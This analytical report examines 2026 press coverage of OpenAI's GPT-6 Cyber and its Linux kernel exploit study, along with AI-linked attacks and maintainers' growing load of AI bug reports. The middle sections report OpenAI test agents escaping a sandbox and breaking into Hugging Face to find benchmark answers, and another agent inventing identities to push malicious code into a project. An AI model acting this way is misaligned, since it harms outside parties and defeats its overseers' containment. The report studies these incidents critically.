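SecurityWeek's headline strongly emphasizes attack, presenting the agents as the ones breaking in. But it also includes the phrase "in OpenAI Research", so readers can tell that this happened in an experiment. HotHardware's headline doesn't indicate this, though Leong explains in the second paragraph that the exploits help a "motivated user" who wants root access. Someone who read only that headline might think that outsiders could now get into any Linux machine.

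Antipov (2026) led with the cost per exploit in *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*. The SecurityLab headline translates roughly as "$1,279 for each root. OpenAI set its AI on the Linux kernel". Russians use the verb, "натравила", for setting a dog on someone. The figure is an average over a run that cost $1.2 million, so it isn't the price of ordering a single exploit. At contest prices, all 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, though Antipov points out that nobody sold them or paid such sums.

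After that headline, Antipov gives more of the study's limits than most of the English-language articles do. It explains that an attacker needs local access, that the agents tested particular configurations, and that the results don't mean anyone can break into any Linux server remotely. It also reports that the pipeline first produced 1,169 root exploits, which fell to 948 after OpenAI removed duplicates.

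Antipov's article reports that in an early run, 20 of 200 successful attacks gained root through a different flaw from the one under test. Those attacks worked, but they didn't show that the tested flaw could be exploited, so counting them would inflate the headline number. OpenAI noticed the problem and tightened its checks. The 10% error rate in the early run doesn't carry over to the final count.

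### Reports in other countries

Fikar's short item for the Czech site Root.cz, *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*, puts the number of flaws in the headline. Fikar correctly reports that the AI generated the patches and that kernel maintainers now have to review them and decide whether to include them, an important point that TechRadar's headline gets wrong. Probably by mistake, Fikar names the model as GPT-5.6 Cyber and gives 219 information leaks where SecurityLab and OpenNET both have 291. The second error looks like a swap of digits.

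Stegmüller (2026), writing for the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, put the new product and the Linux result into one headline, *GPT-6 Cyber: OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux*. The number is as striking as in HotHardware's headline, but "OpenAI meldet" ("OpenAI reports") immediately attributes it to the company, and the summary repeats the attribution.

*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) is the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal's version of a report by the news agency ANI. Its opening emphasizes defense more than any other article's, describing a model that identifies weaknesses, develops "ways to test them" and helps security teams with fixes. The "ways to test them" are exploits, a word the article uses a paragraph later.

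The Ukrainian site InternetUA took the opposite approach. Its article *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), taken from the news outlet zn.ua, opens by describing a cybersecurity crisis caused by a growing number of AI-assisted attacks, but gives no source or figure for it. As in Fortune, the alarm is mostly confined to the opening. The article then covers OpenAI's test results and safeguards, mostly with a focus on defence.

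InternetUA includes two results that sound more worrying than anything in Shao's article. OpenAI worked with Dragos, an industrial security company, to test advanced Daybreak Red models in a laboratory copy of a power station's systems. One model separated the industrial equipment from ordinary network traffic and found two zero-days in software that engineers use to manage protective relays and circuit breakers. In another controlled test, agents built on GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to escape from small virtual machines in OpenAI's infrastructure and run code on the host computers.

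The article describes both as defensive work, which is accurate because OpenAI used the results to improve its protections. Either one could have made an alarming opening, but InternetUA opened with an unsourced crisis instead. This suggests that habit can shape the tone of an opening more than the writer's evidence does.

InternetUA's Ukrainian article also mistranslates a term and overemphasizes critical infrastructure. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same research harness, which the article translates as "equipment". Its summary describes GPT-6 Cyber as a tool for testing the resilience of critical infrastructure. OpenAI is setting up a special group for that work, but the model is for finding flaws in all kinds of software.

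Free Press Journal and InternetUA repeat OpenAI's results on RemoteExploitBench, a test built around flaws in programs such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra, with Daybreak Blue access, refused them all. Like OpenAI's refusal figures from August, this gap mainly reflects how often each model refuses, rather than a difference in skill. The test also seems to be small. Free Press Journal reports that GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, which at 95% implies a total of about 20.

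The two outlets also repeat OpenAI's description of the ExploitGym result as a 51% relative improvement. The score rose by 16.4 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but the larger one sounds more impressive. Free Press Journal attributes the description to OpenAI, while InternetUA states it as fact.

### The reports side by side

The table is based mainly on headlines, summaries and opening lines, which are all that many people see. An article can be more balanced further down, as Fortune's and SecurityLab's are.

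| Report | Headline stresses | First claim below it | Attack or defence | Source of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On the release** | | | | |
| Shao, Fortune | Growing alarm | A model to help security professionals | Attack in the headline, then the market | OpenAI; Gartner on spending |
| Riley, SiliconANGLE | Staying in scope | A version of Astra for authorised research | Defence | OpenAI; Irregular |
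| The Hacker News | Firefox and Linux results | OpenAI's "major step forward" | Mostly defence | OpenAI |
| Abdullahi, eSecurity Planet | Exploits and safeguards | Stronger exploits, restricted access | Even | Stated as fact |
| EconoTimes | Exploit count | The Critical rating | Attack | OpenAI |
| Stegmüller, Hardwareluxx | 948 ways to root | The launch, then the flaw count | Attack | OpenAI |
| Free Press Journal | Finding and fixing flaws | The same purpose | Defence | OpenAI |
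| InternetUA | Flaws in Firefox and Linux | A cybersecurity crisis | Attack, then defence | OpenAI; none for the crisis |
| Yicai | The Critical rating | Release to vetted customers | Even | OpenAI |
| Bot Mutiny | The Critical rating | Results from OpenAI's own tests | Even | OpenAI |
| **On the Linux study** | | | | |
| Kovacs, SecurityWeek | Agents getting root | 948 exploits at about $1,280 each | Attack | OpenAI |
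| Fadilpašić, TechRadar | "Found and patched" | A third already under discussion | Defence | OpenAI |
| Leong, HotHardware | Nearly 1,000 ways to root | "Found and fixed" | Attack, then defence | Stated as fact |
| Antipov, SecurityLab | Price per root | 948 ways to gain root | Attack, then limits | OpenAI |
| Fikar, Root.cz | Flaw count | OpenAI's October search | Even | OpenAI, via Phoronix |

These fifteen articles are a small, hand-picked part of the coverage, with far more from technology sites than from general newspapers and none from television or social media. They can't show how common each framing was in the press as a whole. The judgements about attack and defence are rough, and another reader might judge a few articles differently. The articles do show that certain emphases and mistakes occurred, and OpenAI's own pages help explain where some of them came from.

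### Were the flaws patched?

The clearest error in the coverage is the claim that the flaws were fixed. According to Fadilpašić's headline, OpenAI announced that its model "found and patched" nearly 1,000 issues, and Leong's opening uses "found and fixed". OpenAI wrote in its summary that the pipeline "validated and generated patches for" 948 flaws, and a generated patch is only a draft.

Antipov reports that by the end of the ten-day study, kernel developers had added fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws (about 6%) to the main code. Patches were ready for another 43. The 61 fixes still had to reach users.

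Maintainers had probably fixed more than 61 flaws by the time of publication, since OpenAI's study has a section on how quickly they are working. Free Press Journal reported that by the launch, OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate patches and was still working on other fixes. The 304 findings are about a third as many as the 948 exploited flaws. OpenAI can't have patched nearly all of those flaws if it was still preparing many of the reports.

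TechRadar's headline could be read more generously, since programmers sometimes call code "patched" once someone has applied a fix to a test copy, whether or not the fix reaches users. Few TechRadar readers will take it that way, however. "Fixed" is harder to defend, and Leong's article later explains that the agents drafted candidate patches for people to review.

OpenAI is partly responsible, because a reporter working quickly could reasonably get the wrong idea from its wording. The title *A thousand fewer paths to root* implies that the paths are gone, and it rounds 948 up to a thousand. OpenAI also calls the system a "patching pipeline" before describing it more exactly.

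This mistake made the situation sound safer than it was. An administrator who reads that OpenAI has patched the flaws may assume that an ordinary update will fix them, when most of the fixes are still to come. In this coverage, false reassurance was a more serious error than exaggerated danger, which is what critics of technology journalism usually worry about.

### Were they new?

By Shao's figures, 360 of the 948 flaws, or 38%, were already known, while Fadilpašić writes in TechRadar that only a third were under public discussion. Antipov's figures probably explain the difference. Antipov counts 299 flaws under public discussion, or about a third (32%), and adding the 61 that developers had already fixed gives 360. OpenAI seems to have counted a flaw as known if it was under public discussion or already fixed. If so, the 43 flaws with patches ready must overlap with the other groups.

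If that is right, it also weakens the claim about patching. The 61 fixes would be for flaws that other people had found independently, so OpenAI's patches may have contributed little or nothing to them. The numbers probably don't match by coincidence, but this is still an inference about how OpenAI counted.

None of the fifteen articles calls all 948 flaws new in its headline or opening, but readers could easily think they are, because so many of the articles use the word "found". HotHardware, Root.cz, Hardwareluxx and SecurityLab all use it for the full number. The word is accurate, since the agents did find each flaw in the code, but most people will assume that a newly found flaw was previously unknown. Shao avoids this by giving the number of new flaws, 588, in the same sentence as the 948.

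Bot Mutiny, a small site about AI, wrote in its summary that the model turned 948 Linux bugs into exploits and found 81 "new" Firefox flaws. This was an even simpler way to distinguish the two results, because the different verbs needed no extra explanation.

The Hacker News is less careful, crediting the model with enabling the "discovery" of the Linux exploits and the Brotli flaw. According to InternetUA, GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models helped to develop and check exploits for the Brotli flaw, which could let an attacker run code remotely in affected programs. InternetUA does not say who first found the flaw. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and treating them as one makes the evidence that the model can find flaws look stronger than it is.

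### Were the study and the release the same story?

Several outlets combined the Linux study with the launch. EconoTimes credited GPT-6 Cyber in its headline with developing the 948 exploits, and Hardwareluxx put the model's name before the number of exploits. These outlets were following OpenAI, which also credited GPT-6 Cyber in its launch announcement.

News coverage tends to leave out the pipeline, the $1.2 million bill and the people who checked the results. "GPT-6 Cyber developed 948 exploits" makes it sound as if the model did this alone. A Daybreak Red customer gets access to the model but would still need a comparable pipeline, budget and staff to get comparable results.

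Coverage that treats the two events as unrelated can also mislead. SecurityWeek reported that an unreleased model had found 948 flaws, and the next day The Hacker News connected 948 Linux exploits with GPT-6 Cyber. A reader who didn't know that these were the same flaws might conclude that OpenAI had two such models, or had found nearly 2,000 flaws.

### Who checked the figures?

Most outlets attributed the numbers to OpenAI, which is better than stating them as facts. But TechRadar misstated OpenAI's claim about the patches in a headline that begins with "OpenAI says".

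Shao, Riley, Antipov, Fikar, InternetUA and Yicai quote nobody outside OpenAI about the model. Shao cites Gartner, but only on spending. Riley comes closest to an independent view by reporting Irregular's results, but these come from OpenAI's system card. InternetUA describes the work with Dragos but includes no comment from Dragos.

The number of articles adds little to the evidence. Fikar gives the Linux news site Phoronix as the source for the Root.cz item. InternetUA took its text from zn.ua, Free Press Journal relied on ANI, and Slashdot drew on Axios. Each of these chains starts with OpenAI, so ten articles that give the figure 948 are repeating a single count. Each retelling can also introduce errors, such as changing 291 to 219.

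Bot Mutiny was unusually open about what it had not verified. Its article, published eight days after the launch, warns that every figure comes from OpenAI's own tests and says the site read the announcement but not the system card or the full test data. It also repeats a Crypto Briefing report that Mozilla had credited OpenAI in the security notice for Firefox 159, but says the site did not check the notice.

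Reporters on a same-day deadline had no chance to test the model, and publishing an exploit to prove a point would have been irresponsible. But they could have asked the Mozilla engineers who had judged the severity of the Firefox flaws, the kernel maintainers who were receiving OpenAI's reports, or the few customers who had been trying the model since at least September. A maintainer could have told TechRadar in one email whether the flaws were patched.

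## Reported attacks behind the alarm

Incidents earlier that year may have been behind the "growing alarm" in Fortune's November 2026 headline. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in October website operators around the world took their sites offline because of two flaws that researchers had learned to exploit with AI.

The reported events, often grouped together as "AI attacks", are of three kinds. In the first, researchers use AI to work out an attack and then report the flaw so that someone can fix it. In the second, an AI agent gets out of a test and into other people's systems without anyone intending it. In the third, someone deliberately uses AI to break into a computer. Most people probably think of this third kind when they read about AI-driven attacks, but it has the least public evidence.

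No account of these incidents links GPT-6 Cyber to an attack, and The Hacker News names no attack in its article on the model. The main incidents all happened before the model's release on 5 November. The lack of reports since then is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because few people had access to it and investigators can take months to work out which tools an attacker used.

### PHP2Shell

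PHP is a programming language used on about 70% of websites. PHP2Shell is the nickname of two flaws in it that can let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. In early August, researchers at the security firm Calif, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to exploit them, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). A small group then spent about ten weeks preparing a fix in secret. The fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

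*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did. But *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had come across some of the bugs in 2024, and nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reported that maintainers had known. The AI's clearest contribution was therefore to turn bugs that looked harmless into a working attack. Many projects have old bugs that someone once judged too hard to exploit, and some of those judgements may now be wrong.

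News of the flaws leaked a day early. On 20 October their CVE numbers began to appear on forums with a severity score of 10.0, the maximum, though the official score was 9.2. Calif then published a video of its own exploit by mistake, and on the morning of 21 October the software company Chainguard released packages that already contained the fix. PHP released its emergency updates later that day.

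Popular AI (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell* that many operators, including government agencies and media organisations, switched off their sites as a precaution, so the outages don't show that anyone had hacked them. Japanese banks went offline too. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to use the flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.

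The first well-documented successes came on 24 October. Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, runs decoy servers to attract attackers, and three of them recorded 35 commands from intruders. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) also includes Karimi's caveat that the decoys used a setup that made the attack easier. The intruders tried to contact outside servers, but Karimi's records show no malware download. Two days later CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added both flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 29 October to install the fixes.

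Evidence of PHP2Shell exploitation soon went beyond attacks on decoys, though some accounts mention only those. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign against real firewalls, which is one of the better-documented cases of attackers who had AI tools. Even so, Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, wrote on 27 October that the feared mass exploitation did not seem to have happened.

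In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security field had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins can't settle this, because operators prevented some by patching within hours or unplugging their servers. The BSI's remark that the flaws were harder to exploit than expected is better evidence that the first warnings were too strong. But operators had no good way of knowing that on 21 October, with the exploit video circulating and a score of 10.0 on the forums.

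### Copy Fail

Copy Fail is a local privilege escalation flaw in the Linux kernel that became public in the spring of 2026. A short script can exploit it to get root on many versions of Linux. The security firm Xint Code developed the exploit after pointing a language model at the kernel for "about an hour", according to The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”*. That hour is probably just the model's running time, and wouldn't include the work of checking the result or the experience the researchers needed to know where to look.

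Random Chaos' *Weekly Recap*, a repost of a roundup by The Hacker News, reports that CISA also added Copy Fail to its catalogue. The listing means that attackers used the flaw, but it doesn't measure the damage or indicate that they used AI. Anyone can copy a public exploit without an AI model. As with PHP2Shell, the evidence for AI's role in Copy Fail is the account of the researchers who reported it, which covers only their own part.

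### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an OpenAI test of how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. OpenAI ran the models with the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. On 8 July some of the agents exploited a flaw in a software service inside that environment and got out. They found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of the company's live systems.

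According to OpenAI's technical report, some of the agents were working on the ExploitGym benchmark and guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions, so they broke into the company to cheat. That is also why OpenAI had moved its ExploitGym tests into more tightly sealed environments by August.

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered any public models or datasets on its site, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*. The agents also attacked one other outside service. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

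Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. By then it had concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but it didn't know which model the agents used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. It could have caught the problem on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity from an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

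AI's role is better established here than in the other cases. Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, which was running the agents, both confirmed it from their own records, and OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its key findings. The intrusion is also stronger evidence of what AI can do than a benchmark score, because the agents broke into real systems without a human directing each step. But to do the same, criminals would need a comparable model without safeguards and the computing power to run many copies of it.

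The research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. In August OpenAI wrote that the attack had not involved GPT-5.6 Cyber or any model then planned for an upcoming release. Those planned models presumably included Astra, the basis of GPT-6 Cyber.

### Other escapes and the regulators' response

Red Sky Alliance, a security organisation, counted four reports of AI models acting without permission, all within four weeks in July and August. In three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each admitted that their models had reached other organisations' systems without consent. The fourth came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its agents invented identities and tried to get a malicious contribution into a real open-source project while working on a cybersecurity challenge. Scientific American reported that most of this unsanctioned behaviour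 came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Increased disclosure may partly explain why four accounts appeared in four weeks. OpenAI's announcement gave other developers a reason to search their own records, and a similar escape a year earlier might have gone unnoticed or unreported.

The European Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). On 2 August it gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office's first requests to developers of advanced models covered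 security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

In early December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes the main legal difficulty, which is that the Act exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers who doubt this are right, the law has a large gap, because developers often test a model's most dangerous abilities before release and with the safeguards off.

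### Attackers who used AI

The campaign that Dream described took place mostly on 23 and 24 October. Greig reports that the attackers started with about 19,000 internet-reachable firewalls and narrowed them to 240 targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. They broke into 24, though the title of Dream's report says 25 servers. On 22 of the 24, they only left a way to return later. On the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, they went further and collected credentials and details of the internal network.

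PHP2Shell let them run commands on a firewall but didn't give them full control, so they added a second exploit, for the Linux flaw CVE-2026-46300. It served the same purpose as Copy Fail, which is a different flaw. Combining the two exploits also shows how a criminal could use exploits like the 948 in OpenAI's Linux study.

Dream recovered the attackers' logs, which record successful break-ins with root access. It was less sure how far the attackers got beyond the firewalls, and wrote of the later steps "if any of these attacks worked". CISA declined to comment on Dream's report. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, thought the campaign matched a Chinese group already known for attacking firewalls and similar devices. His comment gives the report some outside support, but he was relying on Dream's evidence and hadn't investigated the firewalls independently.

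The evidence about AI's role is more limited. Dream found that someone had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that the attackers had used the Chinese AI services DeepSeek and Kimi. These findings don't show whether a model wrote the exploit, tidied up a script or translated a manual, and a skilled group might have managed the same campaign without AI. Dream also treated the use of Chinese models as a clue to the attackers' nationality, along with their language and other tools, but it is a weak clue because people all over the world use Chinese models.

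Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment company Cisco, had more direct evidence in another case. In early 2026 it discovered a Chinese-speaking crime group, which it calls UAT-10147, that breaks into vulnerable web servers. Talos found AI-generated attack plans, scripts and troubleshooting help, and tied this material to real intrusions. The group used AI at several stages, from scouting targets to keeping its access afterwards. Talos concluded that such tools let attackers work at a larger scale and with less expertise. The claim about scale follows fairly naturally from the automated scripts, but the claim about expertise is harder to establish from leftover files, because they don't show how skilled the group was before it had AI.

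SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and easier to scale but leaves the attacks themselves much the same. Both of these cases fit that description, since the attackers went after exposed machines with known flaws, as criminals did long before they had language models. OpenAI predicted in August that attackers would increasingly use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, sometimes with no human involvement. The known criminal cases don't yet match that prediction, though Hugging Face's experience makes it easier to believe.

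### Open-weight models without safeguards

A criminal who can't get into Daybreak can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In its article on GPT-6 Cyber, The Hacker News said the abuse of such models was growing and linked to a report it published in September on autonomous AI agents.

A team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight models and found that it could modify all of them to get around their safeguards, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Most people wouldn't have to modify a model themselves. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers advertised as having no guardrails. Users downloaded these models 22 million times in 30 days. Publishers added 75 of them in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026, the busiest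 month.

The supply of uncensored models has grown quickly, but download counts don't measure attacks. Some people want an uncensored model for fiction, some are security researchers annoyed by refusals, and automated systems may download the same model repeatedly. The counts also don't measure how good these models are at hacking, and a small model with no safeguards is less useful to an attacker than a strong one that occasionally refuses. To find out how much abuse has grown, someone would have to identify these models in actual intrusions over time, which is difficult, as the Dream case shows. DeepSeek and Kimi both come from companies that publish model weights, but the traces Greig describes don't show whether the attackers ran their own altered copies or used the ordinary online services.

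### How soon attacks follow disclosure

A common fear is that AI lets attackers exploit a flaw before anyone can install the fix. Three web flaws from 2026 show how short the interval can be:

| Flaw | Public disclosure or fix | First reported activity | What observers saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyShell, in the online shop software Magento | 23 March | Within hours | Successful attacks |
| wp2shell, in WordPress | 17 July | Within hours | Public exploit tools, then scanning |
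| PHP2Shell | 21 October | 17 October | Attempts |

MacDonald's *Magento PolyShell* gives the PolyShell date, and *wp2shell hits WordPress*, by the security software company Elastic, gives the WordPress date. Elastic was beginning to see traces of the WordPress attack on its customers' machines when it wrote.

Whether PHP2Shell was exploited before or after its fix depends on whether failed attempts count as exploitation. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to four days before the fix. In *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), OffSeq reports the first suspicious request to its decoys about 16 hours before the fix. The first clearly dated successes came two or three days after the fix, on Dream's firewalls and Karimi's decoys. The same flaw can therefore be recorded as exploited four days before its fix or three days after, so an average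 that mixes attempts with successes would be close to meaningless.

Arghire's date is also three days before the forum leak. Perhaps the secret had already leaked elsewhere, or someone had independently worked out the attack from the bugs found in 2024. The early requests may also have only looked like PHP2Shell in hindsight.

These are three of the year's most prominent web flaws, and a flaw that nobody attacks for six months rarely makes the news. The three cases show that administrators sometimes have only hours to respond, but not how long they typically have or whether that time has shrunk. The speed of the attacks also doesn't prove that AI was involved, because attackers were already exploiting some flaws within hours when language models couldn't yet help them.

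### From cases to frequency

Even carefully documented cases can't establish what share of break-ins involve AI or whether that share is rising, because they include only what investigators happened to notice and chose to publish. Dream and Talos learned that AI was involved because the attackers left files behind. A more careful group would have deleted them, and a script written by a model can look just like one written by a person, so some AI-assisted attacks must go unrecognised. On the other hand, an AI angle makes an ordinary intrusion more newsworthy, and the companies that publish these reports usually sell protection.

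Cloudflare's count of millions of attempts is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because a single person with a script can send a great many requests. OffSeq's decoys recorded PHP2Shell activity from only nine internet addresses in the first 48 hours, one of which sent 269 requests. The decoys also couldn't be breached, so OffSeq could see what people tried but not whether it would have worked.

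Better figures would have to come from organisations that investigate many break-ins, check each one for AI use, and report the cases where they find none.

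## What maintainers' records and surveys show

Open-source maintainers were complaining about AI-generated reports long before OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, but their complaint had changed by the time it came out. In 2025 they mostly objected that the reports were wrong, but by the spring of 2026 the problem was how many were correct.

These reports create three kinds of work, though news stories tend to treat them as if they were all the same. A false report takes up maintainers' time without benefiting the project. A real but minor bug should be fixed at some point but puts hardly anyone in danger. A real vulnerability needs a fix, a public advisory and a new release, sometimes urgently. A better filter would greatly help a project overwhelmed by false reports, but would do very little for one with forty real bugs to fix.

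The records here come from the Linux kernel and from curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads curl, says it has perhaps 30 billion installations.

### CVE counts in the Linux kernel

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel's stable branches (the versions that keep receiving fixes after release) and reviews its CVEs, posted a bar chart of CVEs per release on 28 August 2026. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) puts the count at about 500 per release for 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from 7.0 onward and more than 1,500 for 7.2. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* puts 7.0 at roughly 1,200 and 7.2 at nearly 2,000. The "nearly 2,000" in the headlines is therefore partly a guess at the height of a bar and partly a forecast for the next release.

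Yearly totals are more reliable. Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026) cites a table from 30 November that lists 9,787 CVEs for 2026, 3.7 times the 2,667 for all of 2025. In September Kroah-Hartman told Kernel Recipes, a developers' conference in Paris, that the project was fixing 33 CVEs a day. A kernel release takes nine or ten weeks, so that rate gives between 2,100 and 2,300 per release, and the forecast looks reasonable. At the same rate, the 948 flaws that OpenAI exploited would amount to about a month of CVE fixes.

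The rise doesn't mean that new versions of Linux are worse. When asked whether the chart showed flaws fixed or introduced, Kroah-Hartman answered "Fixed", the Russian site linux.org.ru reported in *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). Posting as gregkh in the same thread, he joked that some tools seemed to have become better at finding bugs in recent months. He also named version 5.15, from 2021, as the release that introduced the most CVEs.

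The counts also overstate the number of serious flaws, because the kernel's CVE team gives a number to any bugfix it identifies. The team is "overly cautious", in the words of the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, because almost any kernel bug might turn out to be exploitable, and often nobody can tell when fixing it. Most of these CVEs are also irrelevant to any one machine, which uses only part of the kernel. In a July email, *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Greg KH, 2026), Kroah-Hartman recommended comparing the files that each fix touches with the files a company actually uses. On a normal system, this leaves about 10% of the CVEs.

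That email answered people alarmed by the release of more than 400 kernel CVEs on one Sunday. Kroah-Hartman explained that he had fallen behind on reviewing them during six weeks of conferences and holidays, then caught up over a weekend. A sudden jump in the count can therefore result from clearing a backlog.

In the same discussion, Alsawaf (2026), who works on the kernel at the Linux distributor CIQ, wrote in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* that he had used Anthropic's Claude models to find out how many of the new CVEs mattered. The models sorted all 481 kernel CVEs published since 1 July. A cheap model dropped 214 after reading only their descriptions, then another 204 after reading the code changes. A stronger model studied the remaining 63 in depth, dropped 36, and then tried to refute its own findings on the last 27. The final report lists nine high-impact flaws, each requiring particular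 hardware or an optional service. None of the 481 required an industry-wide emergency update.

The count of nine is probably too low. The report dismisses some flaws because developers have already fixed them, including one in the kernel's virtual-machine code that it says could give an attacker more privileges. But the kernel team normally assigns a CVE only once a fix exists, so nearly every flaw on the list has already been fixed, and a fix doesn't protect a machine that hasn't installed it. Models that only read code may also miss what trying to exploit a flaw would reveal. Even so, Alsawaf and Kroah-Hartman both conclude, by different methods, that most kernel CVEs don't threaten most machines.

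### What reaches the kernel's security team

The number of private reports to the kernel's security list is a better measure of maintainers' work than the number of CVEs. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in April, Willy Tarreau, lead developer of the network software HAProxy, said the list used to get two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week over the following year, and the extra reports were AI slop, or worthless AI output. Since the start of 2026 the list had been getting five to ten a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

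Kroah-Hartman had noticed the same change. In a March interview with The Register, *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*, he recalled that the slop had been "kind of funny" and no great worry, because the kernel has many maintainers to share the work. He said the reports started describing real bugs about a month before the interview.

Tarreau also began to see duplicates every day, as different people reported the same bug. Even an accurate duplicate can be as useless to the project as a false report. By May, duplicates had become the main complaint of Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as the Slashdot headline *Linus Torvalds: AI-Detected Bug Reports Make Kernel Security List 'Almost Entirely Unmanageable'* indicates. People with the same tools were finding the same bugs, often on the same day, and the team spent its time forwarding reports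 or explaining that a fix already existed.

One batch shows how the kinds of report mix. At Kernel Recipes, Kroah-Hartman discussed a claim that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 79 kernel vulnerabilities. He had obtained the raw data, and Rupture Brief Tech relays his breakdown from the Linux news site LWN:

- 24 reports described a crash and gave no further detail.
- 14 were not bugs.
- 3 rested on fabricated data.
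- 15 were real bugs that developers had already fixed.
- 26 were real bugs that still needed attention, but six of these were duplicates.

The categories add up to 82 rather than 79, which Kroah-Hartman blamed on the models' arithmetic. Of the 20 bugs left after removing duplicates, seven required someone to mount a maliciously crafted disk image, which the kernel's rules don't treat as a security problem. The 79 claims produced ten fixes. The kernel project merges slightly more than ten patches an hour, so this was about an hour of its normal output, though sorting the reports surely took longer.

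Maintainers also have to review a growing number of proposed code changes, often unrelated to vulnerabilities. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, estimated that a third to a half of 648 patches in one release cycle were low-priority changes driven by AI. "We are completely overwhelmed," Kicinski wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. In November another developer, Lorenzo Stoakes, stopped offering reviews outside the areas he maintains. He told The Register that AI-generated work had gone from something he saw once a week to half of what he reviewed.

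There are some signs of relief. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes Torvalds's November release notes, in which he said he had been told that fixes were now outpacing new reports in BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small sandboxed programs. He thought most other areas hadn't reached that point. Kroah-Hartman was gloomier in July and expected at least 18 hard months.

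### curl: from invented reports to correct ones

According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), curl was getting three or four security reports a week in September 2025. A team of seven experienced maintainers handled them, and only a small fraction turned out to be vulnerabilities. Some reports were entirely made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides for a talk, examines one that blamed a nonexistent function and included a fake debugging session for a crash that never happened. Even honest reports were getting longer, and Stenberg's weekly email of 27 December 2025 mentions one of 736 lines.

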